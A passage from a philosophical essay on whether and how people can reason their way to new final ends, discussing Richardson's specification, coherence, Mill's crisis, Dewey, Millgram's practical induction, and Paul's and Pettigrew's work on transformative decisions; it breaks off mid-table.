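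That leaves two projects with regular volunteers, a garden for hospice patients and the polluted stream behind the hospital. Her rule that doing good means doing good to somebody favours the garden. Then she remembers an old pear tree behind her shed. It has borne no fruit for years and nobody else sees it, but she has spent several winters treating its canker because she thought the tree was worth saving. Either that was a whim or the rule is wrong, and she concludes that the rule is wrong. She adds *by bringing the stream back to health for its own sake*. This rules out the garden, and also putting the stream in a pipe and laying a lawn on top, even if the patients would get more pleasure from a lawn.

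The clause "for its own sake" gives the reason she is to pursue the end, which Richardson's definition allows. It makes the stream's health a final end for her and a constituent of the good she wants to do. The clause about two days a week does neither. Jagannathan illustrates the general point with a student whose goal changes from a fulfilling career to a fulfilling career that is not too time-consuming. The student's new goal is more specific, but it's hard to see how she could pursue it for the sake of the old one. So a specified end may contain clauses that merely accommodate other ends, and only some specifications supply a new constituent.

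The nurse's earlier revisions narrowed her promise and her concern with pain, but the last one widened her rule, from good done to somebody to good done to somebody or something. By Richardson's definition, she replaced the rule rather than specifying it. Restoring the stream for its own sake can specify her original end, *to do some good*, only if that end left open whether the good had to be done to somebody. If it had always tacitly meant good to somebody, restoring the stream for its own sake would not satisfy it, and so could not specify it.

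### Coherence among ends

A person could meet all of Richardson's conditions by adding relevant clauses at random, so he needed a separate test of whether a specification is rational. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, argues that one should choose the specification that yields the best fit among all one's ends. It draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom and on the trained perception that makes a person notice which of her ends a situation involves. For example, an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is embarrassed as well as in pain, and so realise that his dignity matters to what she does next.

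Fit requires more than consistency. Two ends are consistent if the nurse can pursue both, but they fit better if each supports the other or helps make sense of it. Working with the same people every week gives her company and makes hard physical work easier to keep up.

The test resembles what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases to each other until they agree. The nurse let her judgment about the pear tree override her rule, but she also let her general wish for company override the particular attraction of the hospice. Richardson (1994), in *Ultimate ends*, tries to show through invented life stories that people can reason this way even about an ultimate end. He admits that the stories mostly trace where deliberation leads and only hint at the "groping search for equilibrium" that would happen in practice.

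This differs from deduction because nothing about streams follows from the nurse's wish to do some good, even when we add all the facts about her neighbourhood. She also changed several of her premises, which deduction doesn't do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes similar limits on deducing what to do from a moral theory. A theory's concrete implications may seem wrong on reflection and give us reason to revise it. A theory faithful to the complexity of morality will also contain conflicts that its own priority rules don't settle.

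Specifying also differs from weighing. Someone who weighs two conflicting ends judges which is stronger in the case at hand, acts on that one, and leaves both ends as they were. If the nurse had only weighed her freedom against doing good, the same conflict would have come back every week. In Furlan's medical example, a patient refuses a treatment that would benefit him. A doctor might weigh respect for his choices against concern for his welfare. Or she might make both principles more specific, adding clauses about whether he is competent to decide and how large and certain the benefit is, and perhaps find that they no longer conflict. Richardson, whom Furlan quotes, objected to weighing by intuition because of "its arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding".

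### Is specification any less arbitrary?

Bioethicists embraced specification after Richardson named it, but have also made the same complaint about it. There are many ways to specify a principle, and Furlan finds that supporters of specification have not provided a successful way to compare the rival results. He quotes Robert Veatch, who suspected that anyone who specifies conflicting principles must already be ranking them.

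A crude scoring exercise shows why Veatch's suspicion is reasonable. Give each of the nurse's projects +1 for every end it serves, –1 for every end it goes against, and 0 otherwise:

| Project | Easing pain | Difficult work | Company | Growing things | Good to somebody | Total | Total without "good to somebody" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night sitting | +1 | +1 | –1 | 0 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hospice garden | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 |
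| Stream | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | –1 | 2 | 3 |

Once she has dropped her rule, the garden and the stream tie. If easing pain counts double, the garden wins four to three, and if difficult work counts double, the stream wins by the same margin. So to break the tie this way, she would have to weigh the ends by deciding how much each one matters.

Richardson would not accept that fit is a sum of this kind. He has argued that weighing presupposes a common scale of value that doesn't exist, and has urged bioethicists who rely on weighing to keep specifying instead. The nurse could do this by asking what she means by company. If she wants people who will still be there in five years, and the hospice volunteers tend to leave after a few months, the stream fits better. But she could just as reasonably decide that she wants people who like to talk, and then the garden might fit better. Further specification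 often breaks a tie, but a different clause may have been just as reasonable to add.

Several incompatible specifications can therefore cohere equally well. Furlan raises a similar difficulty about the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp, who defends his principles on the ground that they agree with our considered judgments. Kantians and utilitarians could defend their own, conflicting principles in the same way.

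This objection does more damage to a moral theory than to the nurse. People expect to learn from a theory which of two rival principles is right, but the nurse wants a way of life she can endorse, and there may be more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that norms of reasoning plausibly permit some ways of thinking and forbid others without prescribing a single path. Two architects with the same brief and plot will draw different houses, and each can have good reasons for nearly every wall. The nurse's reasoning explains why she is restoring the stream and not sitting on the hospital board, but the objection does show that it does not fully explain why she chose the stream over the garden.

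### Does coherence merely protect inherited ends?

The table also shows a bias towards what a person already accepts. As long as the nurse keeps her rule, the garden beats the stream by four to two, so a test of fit with all her existing ends would have favoured planting the garden. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo 2016) presents specification as a highly acclaimed method of guaranteeing stability in ethical theories. Stability is welcome in a hospital's code of ethics, but it is a drawback if we are asking whether a person can reason beyond what she inherited.

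Suppose a man grew up believing that only his family's honour matters. If he chooses his marriage, work and friends to suit that belief, his ends may eventually fit together better than most people's, but he may also have become very hard to persuade. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, discusses a proposal by Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji that begins from the difficulty that someone with a systematically worked-out ethical position can normally resist any argument from premises he would accept. Coherence is also easy to achieve by wanting less. If the nurse gave up everything except her garden, she would have no conflicts left, but few people would call that an improvement.

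Richardson acknowledges that his examples may seem circular, because the people in them start with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments. In his dissertation, he argues that the same method works for Kantian ends, so it doesn't depend on one philosopher's starting point. But this doesn't show that people who start from different commitments would converge, or that any of them would end up far from where they began.

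Coherence is less conservative in practice than this suggests, because few people inherit ends that fit together. In *Ends in deliberation*, Richardson (1994) treats ends as multiple and conflicting, so which of them should give way is a serious question. The nurse's fondness for one diseased tree was a small, neglected part of what she had inherited, but it was enough to overturn a large part, a rule she had followed for forty years, without correction from anyone else.

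But coherence did not require that result. She could have removed the same conflict by deciding that she had been silly about the tree. If her judgment about the tree has some authority of its own, perhaps because she learned something from looking after it, coherence is not the only test she is using. Experience could serve as an independent check on a specification, but someone who relies on it requires more of ends than that they fit each other.

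### Found or stipulated?

Furlan also objects that Richardson makes incompatible claims. Richardson says that a specified norm stays faithful to the original, since whatever satisfies it satisfies the original too, but also that specification resolves conflicts by changing a norm's content. Furlan does not see how a norm can both keep its content and change it. But adding to an instruction changes its content while leaving the earlier part in force. If a customer orders a table and later adds that it must be oak, any table that satisfies the new instruction also satisfies the old one. The objection is stronger when a person wants to correct an end rather than add to it. Narrowing an end can never admit a case that the original excluded, which is why the nurse had to replace her rule.

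If her original end left open whether a clean stream counts as good, she may have settled the question by discovering the answer or by stipulating it. Pure stipulation seems too easy, since she could not make collecting bottle tops a way of doing good just by announcing that it counts. But if her end already contained the answer, it was not really indeterminate, and she only learned what she had wanted all along.

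In later work Richardson defends a third possibility for morality. Cruft (2023) explains in *Moral powers and the moral community* that, on Richardson's view, the moral community can create new norms that make determinate what was previously indeterminate. First, two people work out together how to respect a right that one of them holds but whose content is unclear. Wider society may then accept their solution, and finally the moral community as a whole ratifies it. Until then there is no answer to discover, but the two people cannot stipulate whatever they like, because they have to find a way of respecting that particular right.

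Something similar may be true of one person's ends. The idea of a journey without changes or stops did not already contain the design of Aramis, but it ruled out most designs. The nurse likewise had to make a decision about the stream, and she could have made it badly. This account leaves unclear how much of the result comes from the constraint and how much from the choice. In her case the choice seems to have mattered quite a lot, since the garden would have met the same constraints.

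### Searching for an end from either direction

Jagannathan doubts that specification is deliberation, at least in Aristotle's sense. He discusses Richardson's example of Charlene, a student who hopes to become surgeon-general. She discovers that she would have to cheat in organic chemistry to have a chance of getting into medical school, and she refuses. On reflection, she no longer wants the respect of people who don't mind such cheating. She has done better in history and philosophy anyway, and she settles on a career in law. Richardson treats this as successful deliberation about ends. Jagannathan replies that Charlene has not yet decided to do anything, not even to sign up for a law school entrance test prep course. She has adjusted her beliefs about which careers would suit her, but for Aristotle deliberation has to end in the choice of something she can do.

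This is a reasonable point about Aristotle, but it doesn't show that Charlene failed to reason about her ends. She began with one career goal and finished with another, and could say why. Jagannathan himself allows that specification can be an important step in deliberation.

Jagannathan himself argues that Aristotle's deliberator searches for an action that realises her end, much as a geometer searches for a construction. In the first proposition of Euclid's *Elements*, the geometer has to construct an equilateral triangle on a given line segment. He draws a circle around each endpoint, with the segment as radius, and takes a point where the circles cross as the third corner. The task did not mention circles, and no set procedure would have led him to them. A deliberator likewise has no fixed route, on Jagannathan's view. She may start from her end, from a possible answer, or from the resources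 she has.

This is probably closer to how people find new projects than moving steadily from the general to the particular. The nurse might have seen the stream from a diverted bus, wondered whether clearing it could be the good she was looking for, and only then worked out the clauses that would connect it to her wish. Her search can lead her to possibilities she would never have reached by thinking about the words "some good". Richardson's test still applies, because she has to ask how whatever she finds fits with the rest of what she cares about.

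### How far specification answers the arguments against new ends

Specification is compatible with Hume's claim about ideas. When the nurse retired, she already had every idea she needed to specify her end, and specifying an end normally means combining familiar concepts in a new way. For the same reason, specification does little to show that people can conceive of ends remote from all their experience.

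Hume's claim about ends relied on the premise that giving a reason for wanting something means naming a further thing one wants it for. The nurse can give a different sort of reason: a healthy stream is part of the good she hoped to do, and restoring it suits her love of hard work and good company and agrees with what she thought about the tree. She isn't claiming that the stream will produce something else. If this counts as reasoning, instrumentalism is too narrow. But a follower of Hume can point out that she wanted to do some good before she specified anything. Specification always needs an existing end to work on, so it does not explain how anyone acquires the first one.

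It gives a partial answer to the continuity dilemma. The nurse's decisions about fixed days and regular company added little that she did not already value. Her decision about the stream is a better example, because she had been indifferent to streams. Her old values supported the new end without requiring it, since plenty of gardeners nurse their own trees and, without inconsistency, care nothing for streams. She reasoned by proposing an end, looking for conflicts with her other ends, and deciding which of them to revise. A sceptic who asks what she contributed can look at those decisions. The most important was to give up her rule. Richardson's definition of specification does not cover that revision, and the test of coherence permitted it without requiring it.

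A person can also conclude that an end fits without caring about it. The woman in Callard's example could remain indifferent to the activism she thought she ought to value. Similarly, the nurse could finish all three rounds at her kitchen table with a sensible plan but no feeling for the stream. She would have good reason to turn up on the first morning, but the stream's health would not yet be a final end for her. If she comes to care about it only after a winter of working in the water, her reasoning about fit will explain why she was there, but we'll need another account of what she learned from the work.

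## Finding out by experience what is worth wanting

The nurse may have learned from her winter in the water that the stream was worth caring about. If so, people can find out what to want by trying things, and experience can supply ends that upbringing did not. John Stuart Mill gave this idea its best-known name in *On Liberty*, where he asked society to allow different "experiments of living". In a passage that Lee (2003) reproduces in *Experiments in Living*, Mill wrote that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically" when anyone thinks fit to try them. By then he had already been through such an experiment himself, though not by choice.

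### Mill's crisis

Mill's father, James, took complete charge of his education and brought him up on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure and the absence of pain are the only things good in themselves. Mill recalled in his *Autobiography* that he first read Bentham in the winter of 1821, at fifteen, and from then on wanted to be "a reformer of the world". He expected to find his own happiness in this work, and he congratulated himself on choosing an end he could always make progress towards and never exhaust.

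Mill's education also included a theory of where ends come from, which held that people love or hate things because education or experience has attached pleasant or painful ideas to them. On this view, a good education attaches pleasure to whatever benefits mankind, and Mill's teachers had tried to do this with praise and blame, reward and punishment.

In the autumn of 1826, when he was in low spirits, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for could happen at once, and realised that he would not. He no longer cared about the end, so he lost interest in the means. For months he carried on working out of habit, and he later remembered almost nothing of the speeches he gave that year. He still believed concern for other people was one of the surest sources of happiness, but believing this did not make him feel that concern. He blamed his training in analysis,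 which he thought wore away every feeling that rested only on association.

Mill began to recover by chance, while reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. Marmontel described losing his father as a boy and suddenly feeling that he would make up for everything his family had lost. The scene moved Mill to tears, and he was relieved that he could still feel something. Two years later he picked up Wordsworth's shorter poems out of curiosity. They gave him a pleasure in quiet contemplation that did not depend on struggle and would grow richer with every improvement in people's lives. This answered his fear, which had troubled him since 1826, that there would be nothing left to enjoy once the reformers had won and everyone was free and comfortable.

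Mill came to believe that people become happy only by pursuing something else for its own sake, such as the good of others or an art. He also decided that cultivating the feelings was one of the main requirements of a good life, whereas before he had thought almost entirely about outward circumstances and training people to think and act. But he insisted that he had never doubted that happiness is the end of life. A sceptic could therefore say that he had only found better means to the end his father gave him. This is partly right, but Mill came to see contemplation as part of a happy life and not merely a means to one, so his conception of the good now included something new.

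It is less clear that this constituent came from outside his inheritance. Mill had loved mountains since a boyhood trip to the Pyrenees, and he said this love was the foundation of his pleasure in Wordsworth. But he added that Walter Scott described scenery better than Wordsworth, and that a second-rate landscape showed it better than any poet. Wordsworth helped him by expressing thought and feeling stirred by beauty, and nothing in Mill's education had taught him to look for that.

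Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats Mill's life as a test of a conception of the good. On her reading, as Schliesser (2024) explains in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, James Mill carried out the experiment on his son, who could refute the theory behind it because he had broken down and Bentham's ideas gave him no remedy. For Anderson, the crucial test is whether a conception of the good offers "a perspective of self-understanding which is both personally compelling" and able to explain and resolve the person's predicament. Mill's revised view does fairly well on this test because it can explain both his collapse, as the result of analysis without any cultivation of feeling, and his recovery, through poetry that supplied that cultivation.

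As an experiment, though, this was weak. It had one subject, who published nothing about it in his lifetime and who admitted that it began in the sort of dull mood everyone occasionally has. He may have had a depression that would have lifted anyway. He also lost his pleasure in music and in his favourite books, so his indifference was poor evidence against reform in particular. His recovery is more informative, because some things helped and others did not. Reading Byron made him feel worse. But when Mill persuaded his friend John Roebuck, who loved poetry, to read Wordsworth, Roebuck dismissed the poems as being about flowers and butterflies. At most, then, Mill discovered something about what was good for people like him. He seems to have partly accepted this, since he called Wordsworth the poet of "unpoetical natures".

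### Dewey's provisional ends

Few people have a breakdown as dramatic as Mill's, but most people sometimes find that what they usually do no longer works. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that ends arise on these occasions. He distinguished prizing something, which means simply liking or cherishing it, from appraising it, which means asking whether it is worth going after. People appraise things when they cannot just carry on, and the result is what Dewey called an end-in-view, an aim that a person adopts for the time being to resolve a difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, describes the process, which would go like this for the nurse:

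1. Circumstances block a habit. She has gone to the ward for forty years, and one Monday she has no ward to go to.
2. She feels uneasy before she can say what is wrong. She tries to describe the problem, and she imagines various ways of solving it and how she would feel about the results.
3. She adopts an end-in-view, which is to get the stream clean by spring.
4. She acts on it and discovers its costs and satisfactions. Her shoulder hurts, and she enjoys the mornings more than she expected. She also learns that insects and young fish were sheltering among the dead branches she has been dragging out.
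5. She revises the end. She now wants a living stream, which is a good deal messier than the clean one she had in mind.

A value judgment is therefore a kind of prediction, which the encyclopedia sums up as "try it, you'll like it". People test the prediction by trying the thing and seeing whether they like it. If they don't, they may have chosen the wrong solution or misunderstood the problem, just as a doctor may reconsider a diagnosis when the treatment fails.

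Dewey denied that any end is fixed in advance because he thought people cannot judge an end properly until they know what it involves. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She could cross on a narrow log, but her balance is poor and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side, so getting to the lake now seems less attractive. She would be reasoning badly if she treated the lake as settled and thought only about how to reach it. Every end also has consequences of its own, which may be good or bad, and circumstances change. People also never know what they would have thought of the ways of living they did not try.

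An instrumentalist will reply that the walker already wanted to avoid injury, so she has only balanced one old desire against another. Dewey conceded part of this. He wrote that judgment always runs up against "the brute act of holding something dear", because the walker could not decide if she cared about nothing. But he denied that her existing concerns come with preset weights. Suppose a man who usually buys cheap, durable suits needs one for job interviews. He has to decide how much style matters this time, and he may not know until he sees particular suits and thinks about how he will use them. Afterwards, he may go on caring more about style. The nurse faced the same difficulty when the garden and the stream tied, since she had no preset weights for company and hard work. She might have learned more by trying each for a few weeks than by deliberating for another evening.

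The suit is still a modest example, because the man already liked style somewhat and Dewey shows how he could come to like it more. If the nurse had begun with no feeling for streams, we would need to know how working in one could give her a reason to care about it.

### Practical induction

Elijah Millgram argues that people learn what matters by generalising from experience, which he calls practical induction. Buckareff, reviewing Millgram's book *Practical Induction* (1997), gives the example of a man who has drunk many pints of Guinness, each of which was worth drinking, and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. He generalises from particular cases, just as someone who observes that many swans are white might conclude that swans in general are white, but his conclusion is about what to pursue.

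Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, gives a fuller example. Michelle worked for a company that looked after office plants. When one of her trees lost nearly all its leaves, she tried to save it because replacing it would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. She had not expected to find this so thrilling. She concluded that she liked the challenge of bringing living things back to health, an end unrelated to her original aim of saving money, and decided that her next job would involve it.

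Millgram thinks pleasure plays the same role in this reasoning as observation does in reasoning about facts. Someone who opens the fridge to check for milk forms a belief by looking, without inferring it from her other beliefs. She could be mistaken and may later change her mind. Michelle's pleasure was likewise an immediate judgment, made while she worked, that the work was worth doing. It was also fallible, and Millgram mentions drug addiction as a case in which something can be pleasant without being desirable.

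This would change the explanation of why Hume's questions to the man who takes exercise stop at pleasure and pain. Hume thought they stopped there because the man had reached something he wanted for no reason. On Millgram's account, "it's pleasant" stops the questions because it reports what the man found when he tried the thing, much as "I looked" does when someone asks how he knows about the milk. Someone can still challenge the report by arguing that the man should not have enjoyed it.

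It also suggests a more direct reply to the continuity dilemma than specification does. When someone opens the fridge and forms a belief about what is inside, that belief does not follow from her earlier beliefs, but it is not random either. If pleasure can be evidence that something is worth wanting, a new end can likewise rest on evidence that was not contained in any of the person's old values. She still has to reason about this evidence. Michelle had to work out whether she had enjoyed trees, saving money or rescuing something that looked dead, and a different answer would have led her to a different job.

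Millgram argues that pleasure guided Michelle in finding out what to want but was not her goal. The obvious rival explanation is that she wanted pleasure all along and learned by ordinary induction that reviving plants produces it. Millgram replies by comparing pleasure to conviction. People usually finish an inquiry with firmer convictions than they had at the start, but they were looking for the truth, not the feeling of being convinced. A man who knows that he always believes well-groomed young salesmen would be foolish to seek them out just to have more beliefs. Likewise, if Michelle had cared only about her own pleasure, she would not really have cared about the trees.

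We can check which description is right by asking what Michelle would do when her pleasure was not at stake. If she moved abroad and paid someone to look after the tree, a desire for pleasure would not easily explain her choice, especially if she never expected to see the tree again. That explanation would be more plausible if she forgot about trees as soon as she discovered sailing. So practical induction probably describes some changes of this kind and not others, and Millgram accepts that people sometimes just learn what satisfies a desire they already had.

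### Boredom, misery and unfamiliar work

Displeasure can be evidence too. Millgram describes Pat, who waitressed in New York while trying to become a dancer. She started each job with enthusiasm, came to hate it, fought with the boss and got fired, and the jobs got shorter and shorter. She cried constantly and could not manage her errands or her rent. Eventually she noticed that some parts of her life were going well and easily, and that waitressing was not one of them. She walked out on the first day of a new job before taking an order. Her misery was better evidence than Mill's because she could compare her work with the things that were going well, whereas Mill could not enjoy anything.

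Boredom seems to be a problem for the comparison with observation. If someone looks in the fridge twenty times, she becomes more certain that there is milk, but the twentieth glass of milk gives her less pleasure than the first. Millgram replies that the twentieth glass really is less desirable, so her boredom is accurate. He compares it to repeatedly asking a bank for one's balance when each request costs three dollars. The bank correctly reports a lower balance each time.

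That answer works for milk, but boredom with an occupation is harder to interpret. Someone who is bored after a year of restoring streams may have learned that the work isn't worth devoting a life to, or may have mastered the easy part, or may need a holiday. Comment's *To the Bored All Things Are Boring* accepts that boredom provides useful data, but argues that it takes practical wisdom to tell whether to put up with a boring situation or change it. This need for judgment isn't peculiar to practical induction, since ordinary induction also requires judgment about what a run of cases has in common. But boredom is less conclusive than the comparison with looking in a fridge suggests.

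Millgram's most ambitious argument is that people could not manage without learning of this kind. In an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he contrasts people with migrating birds. Winter comes every year, so natural selection can equip a bird with a desire to fly south at the right time. But people keep inventing new kinds of work, and some move between several in a lifetime, like a chemist who goes on to organise factory floors. Each specialism has its own standards, which outsiders can hardly understand. Nobody could be born with the goals that such work requires, or acquire them in childhood, so people have to learn what matters as they go along. Millgram uses himself as an example. He went into philosophy to establish results that others could build on, but other philosophers took every result apart, and he discovered that he found both the building and the taking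 apart rewarding.

This shows that people cannot get all the ends they need from their upbringing, but not that they have to work out the rest for themselves. Most newcomers have colleagues, and a trainee on a factory floor can learn the goals of the job from a coworker. Those goals are still inherited, just from a different source. Only the first people in a specialism have nobody to copy, so they are the best evidence for Millgram's claim.

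Critics can also argue that people bring very general desires with them, such as a desire for interesting work, and learn only which activities satisfy them. As Buckareff reports, Millgram replies that no existing desire will be general enough to cover everything a person might meet in a new field and also match what she learns there. Buckareff is not certain that this reply succeeds. Millgram's 1993 paper illustrates the difficulty with a man who wants a blender, decides he would rather have a food processor, and then gives up both for a set of expensive spices. An instrumentalist can say that he wanted a kitchen appliance and then, once he chooses the spices, that he wanted excitement in the kitchen. A desire for happiness would cover every case, but the man would still have to find out what would make him happy. Similarly, a general desire for interesting work may explain why Michelle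 was open to a new occupation, but she still had to discover that a half-dead tree would be interesting.

### What counts as success?

Someone who tries out a way of life seems to need a standard for judging it, just as a chemist knows before an experiment what result would confirm her hypothesis. But it is hard to see where that standard could come from. If she had it beforehand, she can learn only how well the new life serves ends she already had. If she acquires it by living that way, she will tend to judge the life favorably because it taught her the standard she is using. For example, a recruit who learns to value obedience in the army may judge the army a success because it made him obedient.

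Anderson's test avoids part of this difficulty, because a conception of the good can fail by its own standard. Mill had been brought up to believe that working for mankind would make him happy. When it did not, he could see that something had gone wrong without having a rival theory. But it is easier to refute a conception this way than to confirm one. Mill compared his state in 1826 to that of people about to convert to Methodism. If he had converted, he might have found in his new faith a compelling explanation of his despair and of his release from it, and the faith would apparently have passed the test just as Wordsworth's poetry did. The test is also little use to someone content with a bad way of life, because she has no crisis to explain.

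Dewey thought the standard came from the problem itself. A solution succeeds if it resolves the difficulty that stopped the person, and does so better than the alternatives she has tried or imagined. This may seem too easy to satisfy, since the nurse's restlessness might have gone away if she had watched television all day. Dewey would ask her to consider the wider consequences, including what sort of person this would make her, but she can judge those consequences only by what she already values.

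He could reasonably answer that the objection confuses two claims. Every test of an end relies on something the person values at the time, but it does not follow that every test relies on the same value. The nurse can judge the stream by whether it gives her good company, and next year she can ask whether company matters as much as she thought. This shows that none of her inherited ends is permanently beyond revision. A series of revisions may still not improve her ends, since each one may only suit the mood left by the last.

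Millgram replies that a person can be pleased without applying a standard. Michelle was surprised to enjoy her morning, and she enjoyed it before she could say why, without checking it against a list of what makes a morning worthwhile. Newcomers to a field can likewise notice that some of their work absorbs them long before they understand what experts count as good work.

Michelle must still have been the kind of person who would enjoy reviving a tree, and a critic may say that this disposition was the standard. Fehige might count it as a desire she already had. But nearly every discovery depends on some prior capacity. To see that there is milk in the fridge, you must be able to recognise a milk carton, but that ability doesn't mean you already knew the milk was there. Michelle's capacity to enjoy the work explains how she could learn that she wanted to do it, but it would be odd to call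 that capacity an end she had been pursuing all along.

### Feelings that upbringing has trained

If pleasure is evidence about value, it matters where people's pleasures come from. Dewey observed that a small child will eat almost anything, but every society teaches its children to find some foods delicious and others disgusting, often long after everyone has forgotten why. He also noted that good and bad people enjoy different things. A person's feelings about what is valuable may therefore reflect what her parents taught her to enjoy.

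The industrialist Robert Owen provides a striking example. In the early nineteenth century he ran the Scottish cotton village of New Lanark as what he called an experiment, and he claimed that it had shown his principles of social reform to be universal. But, as Schliesser notes, the villagers learned those principles from a very early age, and Owen expected them to make the principles their own. If they later said that they liked living by them, this would be weak evidence that the principles were good, because the same training would probably have produced the same answer if they were not. (The village was also very profitable, which is better evidence, though of something else.)

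Training does not always make a feeling less reliable. Millgram (2018), in *Are you Serious?*, remarks that only a barista can see that a shot of espresso is just right, and only a programmer can see that code is clumsy. These people have learned to notice real differences that the rest of us miss. Such training is more trustworthy if something besides the teacher's approval can correct it. Clumsy code tends to break whether or not the instructor liked it, and a barista's customers can send the coffee back. The villagers of New Lanark were supposed to judge the principles by the life they led. If they had learned to approve of that life, there was less to correct their judgment.

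Feelings that go against a person's training are the most useful evidence of what is worth wanting, because the training cannot easily explain them. James Mill did everything he could to make his son John delight in the general good, but the delight gave out. The nurse's pleasure in a stream is also hard to explain by training, since it came after a career in which only people counted. But a feeling that defies one part of an upbringing may come from another part, as John Mill's love of mountains came from a childhood holiday. A feeling also isn't reliable merely because nobody taught it. If a stroke makes a man adore clocks, his pleasure is new and owes nothing to his parents, but once he learns its cause he has reason to trust it less, just as he would distrust the colors he saw if he found that he was wearing tinted glasses.

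People can't check their feelings directly against what is valuable, because every assessment of value involves someone's judgment. They can only compare feelings over time, between people, and with what happens next. Observers of ordinary objects are in a similar position, but they agree more often. Millgram attributes some of the disagreement about pleasures to different things being desirable for different people. This is surely true, and it would explain why Wordsworth helped Mill and not Roebuck. It also makes mistakes harder to detect, because someone who enjoys a worthless pastime can always say that it is good for him.

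Anyone entering a new field faces a further difficulty. At first her reactions are her own, but she knows too little for them to be worth much. Mill had looked into Wordsworth's long poem *The Excursion* two or three years before 1828 and found little in it. After years in the field her reactions are far better informed, but by then the field has trained them. Philosophers, as Millgram notes, admire arguments that historians find fragile, and each group learned its taste from its own discipline. A student who is bored by her first term of Greek therefore has some evidence that Greek is not for her, but the evidence is weak because she cannot yet read Homer. If she carries on, she will have to do so for the sake of something she can't enjoy yet.

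## Working towards a value one does not yet hold

A student who finds Greek boring might keep studying it for a pleasure she cannot yet imagine, but it is not obvious why that would be rational. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should compare their options by how much they value the results, and she doesn't know how much she would value reading Homer. She may also care about different things by the time she can read him. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that both difficulties affect some of the most important decisions people make.

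### Choosing what one cannot imagine

Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, discusses the decision whether to have a child. Our culture encourages people to make it by imagining what parenthood would be like for them and comparing that with life without children. Paul takes this to be an informal version of expected utility theory, according to which a rational person chooses the option *a* with the highest expected utility:

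*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* is a possible outcome, *P*(*s* | *a*) is how likely the person thinks *s* is if she chooses *a*, and *U*(*a*, *s*) is how much she values that result. The sum covers all possible outcomes.

Suppose a man called Daniel is making this decision. He thinks that fatherhood would go smoothly with a probability of ¾ and be hard with a probability of ¼. He guesses that he would value smooth fatherhood at 40 and hard fatherhood at 0, and he values a life without children at 50. Then

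*EU*(child) = ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 0 = 30, and *EU*(no child) = 50,

so he should not have a child.

Paul would object that Daniel has no good grounds for the figure of 40 he assigns to smooth fatherhood. She relies on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a room without colour. Mary knows all the science of colour vision, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves the room and sees it. Until then she can't tell whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, so she can't say how much she would value it. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, and she thinks that having one's first child is another example. If the right figure for Daniel is 70, the expected utility of having a child rises to 52.5 and he should have one. Having a child is the better choice if the figure is above about 67, and according to Paul he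 cannot know whether it is.

He might guess correctly, but Paul denies that a lucky guess would make his choice rational. She doesn't think talking to parents would help either, just as nobody can learn the taste of Vegemite from a description. He also couldn't use a cautious rule, such as choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, because he would still need to know how bad the results are. The argument counts equally against deciding to remain childless. It applies only to people who decide by imagining what parenthood would be like, but that is how most people think they ought to decide.

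Paul adds that having a child is often personally transformative, meaning it changes what the parent cares about most. So even if 40 were the right figure by Daniel's present values, it might not be by the values he would have as a father.

Villiger (2024) surveys the many replies to Paul's argument. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that resemblances to familiar experiences can give people partial knowledge of a new one, often enough to estimate how desirable they would find it. For example, if Daniel thinks that smooth fatherhood is equally likely to be worth 20, 40 or 90 to him, he can use the average, 50, and the expected utility of having a child is 37.5. Paul thinks that looking after other people's children is too different from having one's own to support even a rough estimate. She is probably right that it would not teach Daniel what fatherhood is like, but he only needs to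 know roughly how good it would be, and people can often judge that without the experience. Someone who has never broken a leg, for instance, can be fairly sure that he would not enjoy it.

In her book *Transformative Experience*, Paul proposed that people can make such choices rationally by choosing for the sake of discovery. Daniel may not know what fatherhood is like, but he may know how much he wants to find out, and to learn who he would become. If he values the discovery at 60 and the life he knows at 50, he can rationally have a child.

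This seems right for Vegemite, where little is at stake. It is less convincing for fatherhood, because Daniel would also discover a great deal by emigrating or entering a monastery, and a desire for discovery does not help him choose among these options. The proposal also does little to explain new ends, because Daniel was already curious. If he comes to love his daughter for her own sake, that love will be a new end, but it will have happened to him after a rational choice rather than through reasoning.

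### Choosing on behalf of several selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, concentrates on the change in values. He had struggled for over a decade with the question of whether to adopt a child. He had seen friends become parents and begin to value time with their children above time with their friends, and he knew that the same might happen to him. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, compares a person to a corporate entity made up of selves with different values. He proposes that when we make a decision, we should use a weighted average of how much our past, present and future selves value each result:

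*U*(*a*, *s*) = α₁*U*_past(*a*, *s*) + α₂*U*_present(*a*, *s*) + α₃*U*_future(*a*, *s*)

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. Daniel would put this average into the expected utility formula but keep his present probabilities. Pettigrew's reason is that all members of a group want accurate beliefs, so none can complain if the person deciding uses his best estimate of the facts, though they could complain if he considered only his own values.

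Suppose that at twenty-five Daniel wanted to travel and dreaded family life, but that as a father he would care about his child more than anything.

| Result | Probability | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a child, goes smoothly | ¾ | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Has a child, hard | ¼ | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| **Expected utility of a child** | | **15** | **30** | **85** |
| **Expected utility of no child** | | **60** | **50** | **50** |

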